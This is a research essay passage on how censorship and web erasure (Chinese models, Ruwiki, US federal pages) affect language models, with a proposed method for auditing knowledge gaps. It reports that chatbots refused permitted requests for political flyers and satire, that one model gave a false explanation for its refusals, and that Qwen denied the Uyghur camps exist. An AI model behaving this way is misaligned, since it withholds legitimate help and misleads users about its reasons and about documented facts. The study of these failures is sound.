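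They then tested whether training text could explain the refusals. If it could, they reasoned, each model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between models from China and models from elsewhere. The test isn't decisive, because a model learns from text in all its languages together. If a company left foreign reporting on Xinjiang out of its training data, its model would lack that information in English too.

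In their other test, Pan and Xu asked 30 less sensitive questions, which the Chinese models refused far less often. As they argue, this is evidence against general explanations such as weak technology or different customers. But it doesn't separate the effect of missing text from that of tuning. Pan and Xu had checked that information about these 30 subjects was available on Baidu, the censored search engine. The subjects that Chinese models discuss freely therefore also have plenty of Chinese text to learn from, so missing text would produce the same pattern.

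The best argument for tuning as the cause is that these models declined to answer, when a model that lacks information usually guesses. The timing also fits, since the version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect and refused much less than the later Chinese models. But ChatGLM is only one model, and it came from an academic background. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

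Some of the questions drawn from Human Rights Watch were about ethnic minorities. Pan and Xu describe minorities as a subject on which the government suppresses certain viewpoints but allows, and even publishes, its own account. They consider such subjects less sensitive. If this holds for Uyghurs, a Chinese model will often answer questions about them, and its answers will follow the government's account, so counting refusals would miss most of the problem.

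### Audits of Qwen

Qwen has a far larger reach than the models of 2023. Alibaba has released more than 460 models that anyone can download, and by August 2026 people had downloaded them over 3 billion times (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*).

CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, published on October 2, 2026, reported that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. CBS wrote that Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square" and also that it is "programmed for censorship". The first phrase implies that the model lacks information about Tiananmen, while the second implies that Alibaba programmed it to withhold information it may have.

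Later that month Hirundo, a company that tests and modifies open models, published *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026). It reports that one Qwen model denied that forced-labour camps for Uyghurs existed, and that close to nine in ten of the model's answers on sensitive geopolitical topics showed censorship, political bias or propaganda. Hirundo also wrote 500 questions to test Qwen3-Coder, a model for programmers, and found such faults in 46.6% of the answers.

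A denial, unlike a refusal, leaves the user with a false belief. Missing information alone doesn't explain a denial, since a model that had no information about the camps would have no particular reason to reject the idea. Qwen could have learned to deny them from official text or from tuning. Hirundo's percentages combine censorship with bias and propaganda, so they don't show how common each was.

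Interpretic AI, another company that publishes a modified Qwen, asked Qwen3.8-27B Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. People can run this model on their own computers. Interpretic counted 113 of the questions as politically sensitive, and a second language model classified the answers to 98 of them (87%) as censored. Interpretic did not name the second model or report whether people had checked its classifications. The 87% isn't comparable to DeepSeek's 36%, which was based on all 145 questions and counted only refusals.

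Both companies have an interest in finding faults that their own versions fix. By November 1, no outsider seemed to have replicated either audit, and the Qwen team had not responded, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*.

Developers have recovered many suppressed answers from models of this kind, which shows that at least part of the knowledge was there.

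Slants may be harder to remove than refusals. For *Guided Intelligence*, Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency used several languages to test models linked to ten Chinese companies. It found that developers who built on these models struggled to remove the official guidance. Mills likewise argues that removing the refusals exposes political bias that was already in the model. This would make sense if refusals come mainly from tuning and slants come partly from the training text, although a company can also tune a model to give official answers.

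Chinese chatbots give the official narrative to users abroad too. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, including Qwen and one from Baidu, using accounts set to New York and to Simplified Chinese. All three kept strictly to Beijing's narratives.

### American chatbots and foreign rulers

In July 2026 the Associated Press reported that American chatbots, too, were more willing to criticise some governments than others. The story was based on the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is a group of experts who review Meta's decisions about what people may post. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust but had no part in the study.

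The Board tested ten models in March 2026, eight American and two from DeepSeek. It asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about rulers and institutions, for opinions on these targets, and for arguments or verses in favour of violence against them. The targets came from five places that actively punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The Board sent all requests in English from Australia, repeated each one five times and collected 13,524 responses.

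The models refused an average of 34% of requests for flyers and non-violent limericks about restrictive places, and 14% of those about free places. Refusal rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Free places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
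| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

After allowing for differences between models and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were almost nine times as high for the restrictive places. The 95% interval is wide, from about 3 to 27, because there were only ten places. For opinions, the refusal rate was 41% in both groups, and the models refused over 90% of requests involving violence wherever the target was. So the models' greater reluctance applied to helping someone criticise the rulers of places such as China or Thailand, not to every request about those places.

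Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping. Its refusals sometimes included the false explanation that it would not write such material about any political leader. Criminal penalties or laws against insulting royalty came up in Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning in nearly all its refusals about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. The Board warns against treating either kind of explanation as the real cause of the refusals.

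The Board asked nothing about minorities, but one answer it printed touches on them. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi. Yet when asked whether to support the Chinese Communist Party, the same model advised against doing so and mentioned human rights abuses "notably in Xinjiang and Tibet". Llama therefore had material for a flyer about Xi's government and withheld it when it refused.

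The Board could not determine why the model withheld the material and thinks that several causes may be at work. It suggests that the weaker associations come from training text and the more consistent behaviour from later tuning. The two could also combine. For example, text about the Thai king often mentions that his critics go to prison, so a model that has learned to avoid harm might treat a flyer as a danger to the user. Of the answers that advised against protesting, 57% of those about restrictive places mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of those about free places. The refusals that Ahmed and colleagues counted in the two Chinese scripts did not simply follow the censored text either.

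Fear of local law does not explain the results for Taiwan, where people can criticise the government freely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the flyers and limericks about Taiwan's leaders and institutions but only 7.5% of those about the other four free places. For Claude Opus 4.1 the figures were 82.5% and 47.5%. The models may have learned to treat anything close to China's territorial disputes as delicate. If so, they might be just as cautious about Tibet or Xinjiang, which the Board could test with the same flyers. (Its table on Taiwan seems to have swapped the DeepSeek and Gemini models. The figures under Gemini's name there reproduce DeepSeek's averages from elsewhere in the report, so the table is not good evidence about either company.)

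The Board turned off the extra filters in the cloud services it used and did not test the consumer apps. Its results therefore apply to the models themselves, and people who use the apps may see more or fewer refusals.

In August the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini unintentionally respond like China's censored chatbots, in an article also published by Hindustan Times as *Chinese censorship is leaking into answers from American AI* (2026). According to researchers cited in the article, the companies have done little to fix this. One of the article's examples, an Anthropic model that refused to make a flyer criticising Xi, matches the Board's study.

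On the same day, Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, discussed the Board's results alongside the *Nature* study of state-scripted news. The two support each other only loosely, because the *Nature* study found a slant, in that answers about China were friendlier in Chinese, while the Board found refusals in English. A developer could fix the refusals by changing the tuning and leave the slant in place. Neither study shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated an American model.

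The companies have hardly commented. Tang (2026) reported in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that several of them did not immediately reply when the Associated Press asked about the Board's study, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not answer its questions about the *Nature* study. When Osmonbekov asked for comment in August, Meta declined, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

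Censorship can also pass from one model to another. Staunstrup (2026) reports in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* (Chinese censorship leaks into American AI) that American companies increasingly build on cheap, open Chinese models, and that new research shows the resulting models can inherit some of the Chinese state's censorship along with the abilities. The risk extends to models trained only on a Chinese model's answers. If the Chinese model never mentions the camps, a model trained on its answers can lack the information that the first model withheld.

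## Erasure in Russia and the United States

In Russia, a new online encyclopedia copied all of Russian-language Wikipedia, and its editors then rewrote the parts that conflicted with Russian law. In the United States, the federal government edited its own web pages. Erasure in Xinjiang, by contrast, began with the closure of a minority's websites. The Russian evidence is mostly about the war in Ukraine, with a little on LGBT people, while the American evidence is about transgender people.

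### A copy of Russian Wikipedia

The Russian encyclopedia Ruwiki went online in June 2023. Its founder, Vladimir Medeyko, had been director of Wikimedia RU, the organisation that supported Wikipedia in Russia. He told Novaya Gazeta Europe, in *Party line editing* (2024), that the editing process begins with "deleting everything that raises even the slightest doubt" and continues with advice from lawyers.

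*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan et al., 2025) compares Ruwiki with the Russian Wikipedia it was copied from, using data from May to September 2023. The researchers looked up every article title from Wikipedia's June 2023 archive on both sites. Both sites ran on the same software, which gives each saved version of a page an identification number. If the numbers of Ruwiki's latest two versions of a page also appeared together in Wikipedia's history, the page was an untouched copy. Otherwise, somebody at Ruwiki had edited it, and the researchers compared it with the last version the two sites had in common. The comparison therefore excludes changes Wikipedia's editors made after the copying. It also misses articles that Ruwiki wrote from scratch.

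Of 1,925,452 pages, 97.33% were untouched copies. Ruwiki had edited 33,664 (1.75%), and another 17,745 (0.92%) were unavailable because Ruwiki had deleted them or restricted access to them. Only a little over half of the edited pages had changes in their wording. On the rest, the editors had changed only details such as references, images or labels.

The edited pages were popular, attracting 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, so the number of edited articles understates the editing's importance to readers. Ruwiki's editors worked mostly in office hours, which suggests that they were paid, though Wikipedia's edits may be spread more evenly through the day only because its editors live in more time zones.

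### War, territory and LGBT people

To sort the edits by subject, Trokhymovych and colleagues had a language model summarise each one in at most 40 words. A program grouped similar summaries, then the language model named the groups and moved summaries that did not fit their group. The sorting covered 30,599 of the edited articles. The examples come from the paper.

| Kind of change | Share | Example |
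|---|---|---|
| Territory moved from Ukraine to Russia | 24.2% | A lake in Ukraine's Kherson region is now in Russia |
| Technical labels and templates | 18.2% | Removal of outdated references |
| Labels for places, culture, age and gender | 11.8% | An 18+ label on pages about adult films |
| Words for the war | 11.2% | "Invasion" gives way to broader terms for military action |
| Removal of Wikipedia's warning to edit with care | 10.4% | The page on a medal "For the Return of Crimea" |
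| Descriptions of sanctions | 8.2% | A biography mentions sanctions but no longer the invasion that led to them |
| Legal labels on medicines | 5.3% | The page on the drug trimetozine |
| LGBT rights and history | 0.5% | None given |
| Other | 10.2% | |

The three groups about Ukraine make up about 44% of the edits. Ruwiki had changed 77.5% of the pages about both Ukraine and Russia. Its editors often replaced "Donetsk Oblast", the Ukrainian name of a region, with "Donetsk People's Republic", the name Moscow uses. They most often deleted references to Ukrainian government sites and most often added references to the Russian government or the administrations of occupied areas.

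The finding on LGBT people is much weaker. The group's share corresponds to about 150 articles, and in the first round of sorting only 1.6% of the summaries placed in it fitted. The language model's description of the group mentions the removal of "outdated or derogatory content", which would be surprising for an encyclopedia adapted to Russian law. But the model wrote that description from 20 examples in a group where hardly anything belonged, so it is poor evidence of what the editors did. The paper also doesn't give the total number of LGBT articles, and if there were only 300, Ruwiki would have changed about half of them.

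The study's data also end before November 2023, when Russia declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist, so they cannot show the effect of this or later legal measures. *Under new extremism laws, LGBTQ Russians must fight to survive* (Pisoni, 2026) reports that Russia also declared the Russian LGBT Network, the country's largest LGBT advocacy group, extremist in April 2026.

Journalists have described other cuts. Novaya Gazeta Europe cites a count by the news outlet Bumaga of about 110 Wikipedia articles on the war that were missing from Ruwiki. It also cites graphic designer Konstantin Konovalov's count of 158,000 changed characters in articles about human rights and 205,000 in articles about freedom of speech. One Ruwiki account had removed prisoners' descriptions of torture by Russian law enforcement. Wikipedia's page on Ramzan Kadyrov, who rules Chechnya, had mentioned the murdered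 journalist Anna Politkovskaya several times for her reporting there. Ruwiki kept only a link to her interview with him, so a reader or a model would learn less from its page about what happened to Chechens in the war in Chechnya.

### More rewriting, fewer deletions

*The Anatomy of Censorship and Propaganda* (Zhuravskaya, Matter and colleagues, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias again 20 months after the copying, using changes within Wikipedia as a benchmark for ordinary editing. By then, 27% of Ruwiki's articles had changed at least a little, and 2.8% had changed heavily. Ruwiki had deleted only 0.14%, about 2,700 articles.

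That is far fewer than the 17,745 that Trokhymovych and colleagues could not open in 2023. The two teams may have counted differently, but the drop also fits Medeyko's account, in which editors first remove whatever looks risky and deal with the details later. Zhuravskaya and colleagues conclude that Ruwiki would rather reframe a subject than leave a reader's question unanswered, and that it deletes articles mainly on topics that are hard to reframe. A language model is therefore more likely to learn a slanted account of a subject than to learn nothing about it.

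They also found that the rewriting extends to gender, family life and morality, and that the revised articles promote traditional values. The Economist's *The Kremlin is rewriting Wikipedia* likewise lists LGBT rights among the rewritten subjects. These findings make it more likely that the tiny share in the 2023 data understates what has since happened to articles about LGBT people.

Neither study covers Ruwiki's editions in minority languages. Ruwiki had opened 20 of these by August 2024, including Tatar, Chechen, Sakha and Buryat. Eight that opened in April 2024 had a total of just over 29,000 articles. An encyclopedia matters more to a model in these languages than in Russian, because sites connected with Wikipedia or the Bible supply most of the text for most small languages in FineWeb2. The new editions could be a useful addition to this scarce text if speakers wrote the articles, but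 translations of the edited Russian articles would carry the same slant into languages with little other text to offset it. Ruwiki has been closed to free editing since March 2026, so speakers who find mistakes cannot simply correct them.

### How an edited copy could enter a corpus

A copied encyclopedia is probably harder to keep out of training data than ordinary propaganda. Its articles are long, orderly and grammatical, so quality filters should accept them. Most are also accurate, so a developer who inspects a random sample will probably see nothing wrong. Since 2.8% of the articles were heavily edited, a random sample of 20 would include none of them more than half the time.

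Deduplication creates a less obvious risk. Suppose a 500-word Wikipedia article places a lake in Ukraine, and the copy differs only in placing it in Russia. The two versions share about 98% of their five-word sequences, so FineWeb2's deduplication will almost certainly keep only one of them, which may not be the original. A lightly edited copy can therefore replace the Wikipedia version in the corpus, while a thorough rewrite would be added alongside it. Developers can reduce the risk of replacement by taking Wikipedia directly from the archives the Wikimedia Foundation publishes.

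Medeyko has announced a plan to use Ruwiki to train language models, according to Trokhymovych and colleagues. *Using Encyclopedic Texts for Training and Inference of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explores Wikipedia and Ruwiki as sources for models. In *RuWikiBench*, Grigor'ev and Chernyshev (2025) built a test, based on Ruwiki, of how well models can write encyclopedia articles. A test that rewards models for matching Ruwiki could also reward the official wording, at least on subjects that Ruwiki has rewritten.

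Nobody seems to have published a search for Ruwiki in a pretraining corpus. The nearest evidence comes from other Russian sites. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council think tank's research unit DFRLab, searched Common Crawl for the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish millions of articles. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab also gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentences of articles to complete. The model reproduced one article by the state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times in 2023.

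The same test failed for another Russian site, Reliable Russian News, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorizing any, so the failure does not show that they had no influence. Similarly, finding Ruwiki in Common Crawl would not show that any model had learned from it.

Russian law also affects text outside Ruwiki. Public opposition to the war can bring up to 15 years in prison, and a law of December 2022 extended the ban on "LGBT propaganda". *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for 34 European languages, concludes that Russian-language text on both subjects mostly reflects the state's view because the law suppresses the alternatives. The model's developers therefore filtered Russian text on these topics especially strictly, and they acknowledge that this may also exclude public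 discussion on forums. The filter was meant to counter the law's effects, but it could also remove what LGBT Russians still manage to publish.

There is also far more official text from Russia than from Ukraine. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media, collected 246,984 articles from Russian state outlets and 22,017 from Ukrainian ones to compare their coverage of the conflict. It sorted facts from the English-language articles into 1,476 topics, and more than 1,100 of these contained only facts from Russian outlets.

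More copies of Wikipedia may follow. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked plans by the Social Design Agency, a private Russian firm under Western sanctions, for a network of Wikipedia-style sites meant to shape how people and chatbots understand political issues. The plans are evidence of intent but do not show that the sites have had any effect.

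### Transgender people on US federal websites

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14168, "Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth to the Federal Government". The order required agencies to remove statements that "promote or otherwise inculcate gender ideology", according to *Court finds HHS wrongly scrubbed agency webpages* in Becker's Hospital Review. Nine days later the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, directed agencies to take down web pages that did so.

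The best-known change was to the web page of the Stonewall National Monument in New York, which commemorates the uprising that followed a police raid on a gay bar in 1969. On February 13 the National Park Service removed the T and the Q from "LGBTQ" in the page's first sentence, as National Parks Traveler's *Trump Administration Erases "Transgender" From Stonewall National Monument* (2025) reported. The agency also edited a caption about Sylvia Rivera, a transgender activist who took part in the uprising. It removed "transgender" from the phrase "gay and transgender rights" but left a reference to her helping "trans people", according to The Art Newspaper's *Mentions of transgender and queer removed from US government website* (2025). Kim's *Park Service erases 'transgender' on Stonewall website, uses the term 'LGB' movement* (2025) therefore overstated the change slightly when it reported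 that the site no longer mentioned transgender people at all.

Within weeks, the National Park Service took down whole pages, including those about Rivera and Marsha P. Johnson, another transgender activist at Stonewall, according to Michigan Public's *NPS takes down web pages dedicated to transgender activists and LGBTQ history* (2025). Mentions of bisexuality were later cut from the monument's page, shortly before Pride Month, though a letter published by the Office of Rep. Goldman says they appear to have been restored. In October 2025, 72 members of Congress asked the administration to put back the missing history, according to the Congressional Equality Caucus' *72 Dems Pen Letter Demanding Trump Admin Restore Trans History at Stonewall* (2025).

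### The court case

Doctors for America, a physicians' organisation, sued over the health pages, which its members used to treat patients. In February 2025 John Bates, a federal judge in Washington, ordered the government to restore several of the pages while the case continued. The agencies had removed them "without adequate notice or reasoned explanation", as quoted in Fortune's *Judge tells CDC, FDA to restore webpages, data*.

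The administration argued that a ruling for the doctors would threaten its ability to choose "what to say and what not to say". This is a serious argument, since every new government rewrites official websites. Judge Bates agreed that the government may say what it likes about gender, but found that it had ignored procedures Congress requires, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Judge vacates Trump administration's removal of health web pages*. He refused to forbid such removals in general, so the agencies could try again with a lawful policy.

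On July 2, Bates (2025) ordered the agencies to restore the January 29 versions of the pages that the plaintiffs had identified, and to report weekly until they finished. The plaintiffs listed 212 pages. By late July the government had restored 67 of them, according to *Judge orders restoration of deleted federal health data* (Danford, 2025). On December 5 the government was still reviewing which listed pages it had changed and why, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Defendants' Fourteenth Compliance Report* (2025). The order covers only health pages that the plaintiffs relied on, so it does not apply to the Stonewall page.

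Archives had kept much of what the government removed. The Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine, holds the earlier Stonewall page. The writers' organisation PEN America used it to recover a deleted reading list and published the list in *Transgender books removed from Stonewall National Monument website*. Much less survives of the Uyghur forums.

### When the changes could reach models

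Older crawls keep the earlier text, so any effect on pretraining should come slowly, through newer crawls. FineWeb2's snapshots end in April 2024, so they overlap with Ruwiki's first ten months and contain none of the American edits.

Deduplication complicates this, because the old and new Stonewall pages may be similar enough to count as copies. Suppose crawlers captured the old wording 60 times and the new wording 20 times, and a developer keeps one capture at random. The old wording has a three in four chance of being kept. That chance falls as crawlers capture the new wording more times, even though nobody has deleted the old snapshots.

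Chatbots that look things up while answering don't have this delay. YandexGPT, a model from the Russian company Yandex, has answered questions on Ruwiki from the site's own articles since October 2024, according to Meduza's *A useless add-on* (2025). The articles affect its answers through search, which does not show that Yandex trained the model on them. Meduza found that the service still recommended tools for getting around Russian website blocks, apparently because Ruwiki's editors had not yet revised all the articles they had copied.

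No published study seems to have measured an effect of Ruwiki on a model's training or of the American removals on any model. *TildeOpen LLM* cites an audit in which ten chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in about a third of their answers, but the chatbots may have found those claims through web search rather than learned them in training. The comparison of 37 countries by Waight and colleagues cannot isolate the influence of a single website.

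Erasure is unlikely to have much effect on what models know about Stonewall, because newspapers, books and Wikipedia describe the role of Johnson and Rivera at length, and the government has no power to edit these sources. Specialised health guidance has fewer substitutes. One of the pages still causing problems in July 2025 was about HIV and transgender patients. If few other sites give the same advice, a model trained only on recent crawls could lack it or repeat older advice that nobody has updated.

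## Measuring a gap and finding its cause

If a model gives outdated advice about HIV care for transgender patients, the answer alone can't show that the government's deletions caused the problem, because the model might have answered just as badly if every page had stayed online. To trace a gap to erasure, a researcher has to compare the model's knowledge of the affected group with its knowledge of a similar group whose text nobody removed, and examine the training text as well as the answers. Nobody seems to have published such an audit for Uyghurs, Tibetans or any other persecuted group, but researchers could build much of one from existing tests.

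### What existing benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks test how well models handle minority languages. *TUMLU* (2025) contains 38,139 multiple-choice questions in 11 subjects and eight Turkic languages, including Uyghur and Crimean Tatar. *TLUE* (2025) covers Tibetan but acknowledges that it lacks material on folklore, customs and regional knowledge. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* compares 14 models in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur on six tasks, including reading comprehension and mathematics. A model could do well on most of these tests without knowing that the Uyghur forums existed.

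Other benchmarks measure prejudice rather than knowledge. In *Out of Sight Out of Mind*, Elsafoury and Hartmann (2025) tested whether 23 models associate 270 marginalized groups with insulting language. The groups come from the United States, Britain, Germany and 22 Arab countries, so the list does not cover minorities in China or Russia. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) is a Dutch adaptation of a test based on prejudices that LGBTQ+ people had reported. *WarBias* (2026) covers displaced people and veterans in Ukraine, whom such tests usually leave out. Four of the six models tested preferred stereotypical sentences about at least one of these groups in Ukrainian, while the English scores were mostly balanced. A model that had read nothing about a group might pass these tests, because it would associate the group's name with nothing.

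Tests of historical knowledge come closer. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) covers 500 contested events, 100 of them from China, and pairs a factual account of each with a revisionist one. The subjects include the suppression of minorities and cultural erasure. Five models wrote about the events in 11 formats, such as textbook chapters and museum labels. Depending on the model, 11% to 32% of the responses matched the revisionist account at least as well as the factual one. The rate was 18% for events in China and 38% for those in Guinea, which the study included as a country with little documentation. The paper reports no separate result for minorities, and all the requests were in English.

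The closest precedent for an audit of what models know about a persecuted group is *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, by Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025). They asked five models nine yes-or-no questions about each of four mass atrocities: the Soviet famine in Ukraine, the Holocaust, the Cambodian genocide and the genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda. They asked each question in English and in one other language. The models got 37 of 370 answers wrong, 20 of them about Cambodia. In Khmer, Cambodia's main language, 18 of 55 answers were wrong, compared with two of 45 in English. But the team used Khmer only for questions about Cambodia, so the models may have been bad at Khmer in general, rather than trained on too little Khmer text about the genocide. Asking about another subject in Khmer would help distinguish these explanations.

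### Designing an audit

An audit can start by counting how often the training text mentions the group, provided the model's developers have published that text. Liu and colleagues used OLMo, which was trained on an open corpus called Dolma, and counted the documents that mention both the subject of a fact and the answer. For Chinese, a threshold of 502 documents best separated the facts the model recalled from those it did not, and it classified 75% of the facts correctly. Nearly all the errors were facts below the threshold that the model still recalled, so a low count does not prove a gap. Dolma is mostly English, so an audit in Chinese would need a model trained on an open corpus with far more Chinese text.

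The researcher should also record the source of each mention, because when most coverage of a subject is official, a model's knowledge of it is more likely to be slanted than missing.

The next step is to write questions whose answers are hard to guess. In the audit by Ulloa and colleagues, the expected answer to 27 of the 36 questions was "no", so always answering "no" would have scored 75%. An open question is better, such as which crop an official forced farmers in Yengisar county to plant in 2007. Each answer needs support from at least two independent kinds of source, such as a government yearbook and interviews with exiles. The Yengisar question would need a second source. The questions should cover songs, food and schools as well as politics, because most of what disappeared from the Uyghur web was not political.

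A question must also identify its subject clearly. Ortu and colleagues give the example of a request for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957. They meant the explosion of a nuclear waste tank near Kyshtym but did not name it, and the model described a dam breach. The model might have described the explosion correctly if the request had named it. Where a place or person has several names, the researcher should try each one.

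The model should then answer every question several times in Chinese, in English and, if it can, in the group's own language, because the language can affect how accurate the answers are. In an earlier audit, *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to Bing Chat, Google Bard and ChatGPT, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. None of ChatGPT's answers to the Ukrainian-language questions about atrocities against Ukrainians was fully correct, but it did substantially better on the same questions in English and Russian. The team collected the answers in September 2023, so they are weak evidence about today's chatbots.

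Scoring has to separate different kinds of failure. An error is a false answer, while an omission is a true answer that leaves out the fact in question. A refusal may come from a model that could have answered correctly. Irrelevant replies fit none of these categories. Bing Chat mostly gave such replies when it failed to answer in Ukrainian, which suggests that it could not process the question. A few easy questions on neutral subjects in each language would reveal this problem.

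Omissions need their own category because they are common and easy to miss. Of the GPT-4.1 mini responses that failed the factual test in Ortu and colleagues' study, the judges rated 54.5% as sanitized, meaning they mentioned the event but softened or left out the worst of it. The study's four-point scale has no category for refusals or invented events, although an invented event is one of the better signs of a gap.

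Finally, the researcher repeats everything for a matched group that has not suffered erasure. The two groups should be similar in population, in how much they had published online before the erasure, and in how well known they are abroad. The Uyghurs have no perfect match. Kazakhs in Kazakhstan speak a related language but have their own state, and other minorities in China live under some of the same restrictions. Using several imperfect matches would show whether the result depends on which group is chosen. The researcher could also compare topics within one group, such as Uyghur cooking and Uyghur politics.

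### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher asks a model 200 questions about a persecuted group in China and 200 about a matched group, asking each question in both Chinese and English. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Persecuted group | Matched group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 42% | 70% | 28 points |
| English | 66% | 74% | 8 points |

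The 28 points in Chinese probably overstate the effect of missing Chinese text. The persecuted group may be less famous, or the questions about it may be harder. The English answers give an estimate of this, since the model does 8 points worse on the group even in English. Subtracting the English gap from the Chinese one gives

$$(70-42)-(74-66)=20.$$

These 20 points are the part of the gap tied to Chinese-language text. The method, which economists call difference-in-differences, also removes the effect of any general weakness in Chinese, as long as that weakness lowers both groups' scores equally.

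Assuming every answer is independent, the 95% interval around the 20 points runs from about 7 to 33 with 200 questions per group. With 50 questions per group, it runs from about −6 to 46, so the result could be due to chance. The true intervals are probably somewhat narrower because each question appears in both languages.

The next table breaks the same answers down by type. The last column shows how much each kind of failure contributes to the 20 points.

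| | Group, Chinese | Match, Chinese | Group, English | Match, English | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42% | 70% | 66% | 74% | |
| Error | 22% | 17% | 19% | 16% | 2 points |
| Omission | 16% | 9% | 11% | 8% | 4 points |
| Refusal | 20% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 14 points |

Here most of the difference comes from refusals, so the developer's tuning could have caused it even if the model learned the facts. The researcher would have to test a version of the model from before tuning, if one exists, before attributing the difference to the training text. If errors and omissions had contributed 18 of the 20 points, a gap in the model's knowledge would be much more likely.

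### Other causes of the difference

The calculation assumes that without erasure the gap would have been the same in both languages. Persecution can make this false because it attracts foreign journalists. If their reporting raised the English score for the persecuted group from 58% to 66%, then without it the English gap would have been 16 points instead of 8, and the difference between the languages would have been 12 points instead of 20. The other 8 points would come from extra English text rather than missing Chinese text.

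Other effects make the estimate too small. If nobody translated the deleted pages into English, erasure may have caused part of the English gap too, and the calculation subtracts that part. The model may also use facts it learned in English to answer in Chinese, which would hide some of the effect of the missing Chinese text.

The group's members may never have written much in Chinese, while those of the matched group did. In that case, the Chinese text is missing even though nobody removed it. Poor translation of the questions could produce a similar gap in the model's answers if it affected one group's names more than the other's.

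A shortage of text in a whole language also lowers scores, even without censorship. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) compared two OpenAI models' answers to an international values survey with those of people in each country, using 21 country-language pairs. The share of websites in a language accounted for 72% of the variation in GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy and 44% in GPT-4o's. This effect should largely cancel out in the worked example, because the questions about both groups are in the same two languages. It would not cancel out if the researcher compared answers about Uyghurs in Uyghur with answers about Kazakhs in Kazakh.

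### Developers' own filters

The main rival explanation is that developers removed the text themselves. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined an early case, the English corpus C4, whose developers had dropped every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. This filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white speakers. Software inferred the dialects, so these figures don't establish who wrote the pages. Among the identities in the audit, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a sample of removed documents, only 31% were largely sexual, while others concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

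The problem extends beyond C4. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English models and tested the filtering methods they found. The filters reduced harmful text but also made vulnerable groups more underrepresented.

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues published an audit of four filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen requests to a chatbot and its answers. They tested all seven on English sentences from Common Crawl that mention a gender or a regional origin. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences mentioning each of three groups.

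| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock (filter, list of sexual words) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase (filter, list of slurs) | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Dolma (filter, toxicity classifier) | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT (filter, abuse classifier) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
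| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalized groups too often. Their figures support this for the guardrails, but for transgender people they support it for only one of the filters, the list of sexual words that C4's developers used.

The percentages are shares of the sentences that at least one filter flagged, not of all sentences about a group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 100 of 1,000 about another. If the list of sexual words catches eight of the 10 and 50 of the 100, its rates are 80% and 50%, even though the first group loses far less text. The rates show which filters catch a group's flagged sentences, but not how much of the group's text the filters remove. The figures near 100% for Central Americans may mean that many of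 the flagged sentences about them came from one kind of page, such as sexual advertising.

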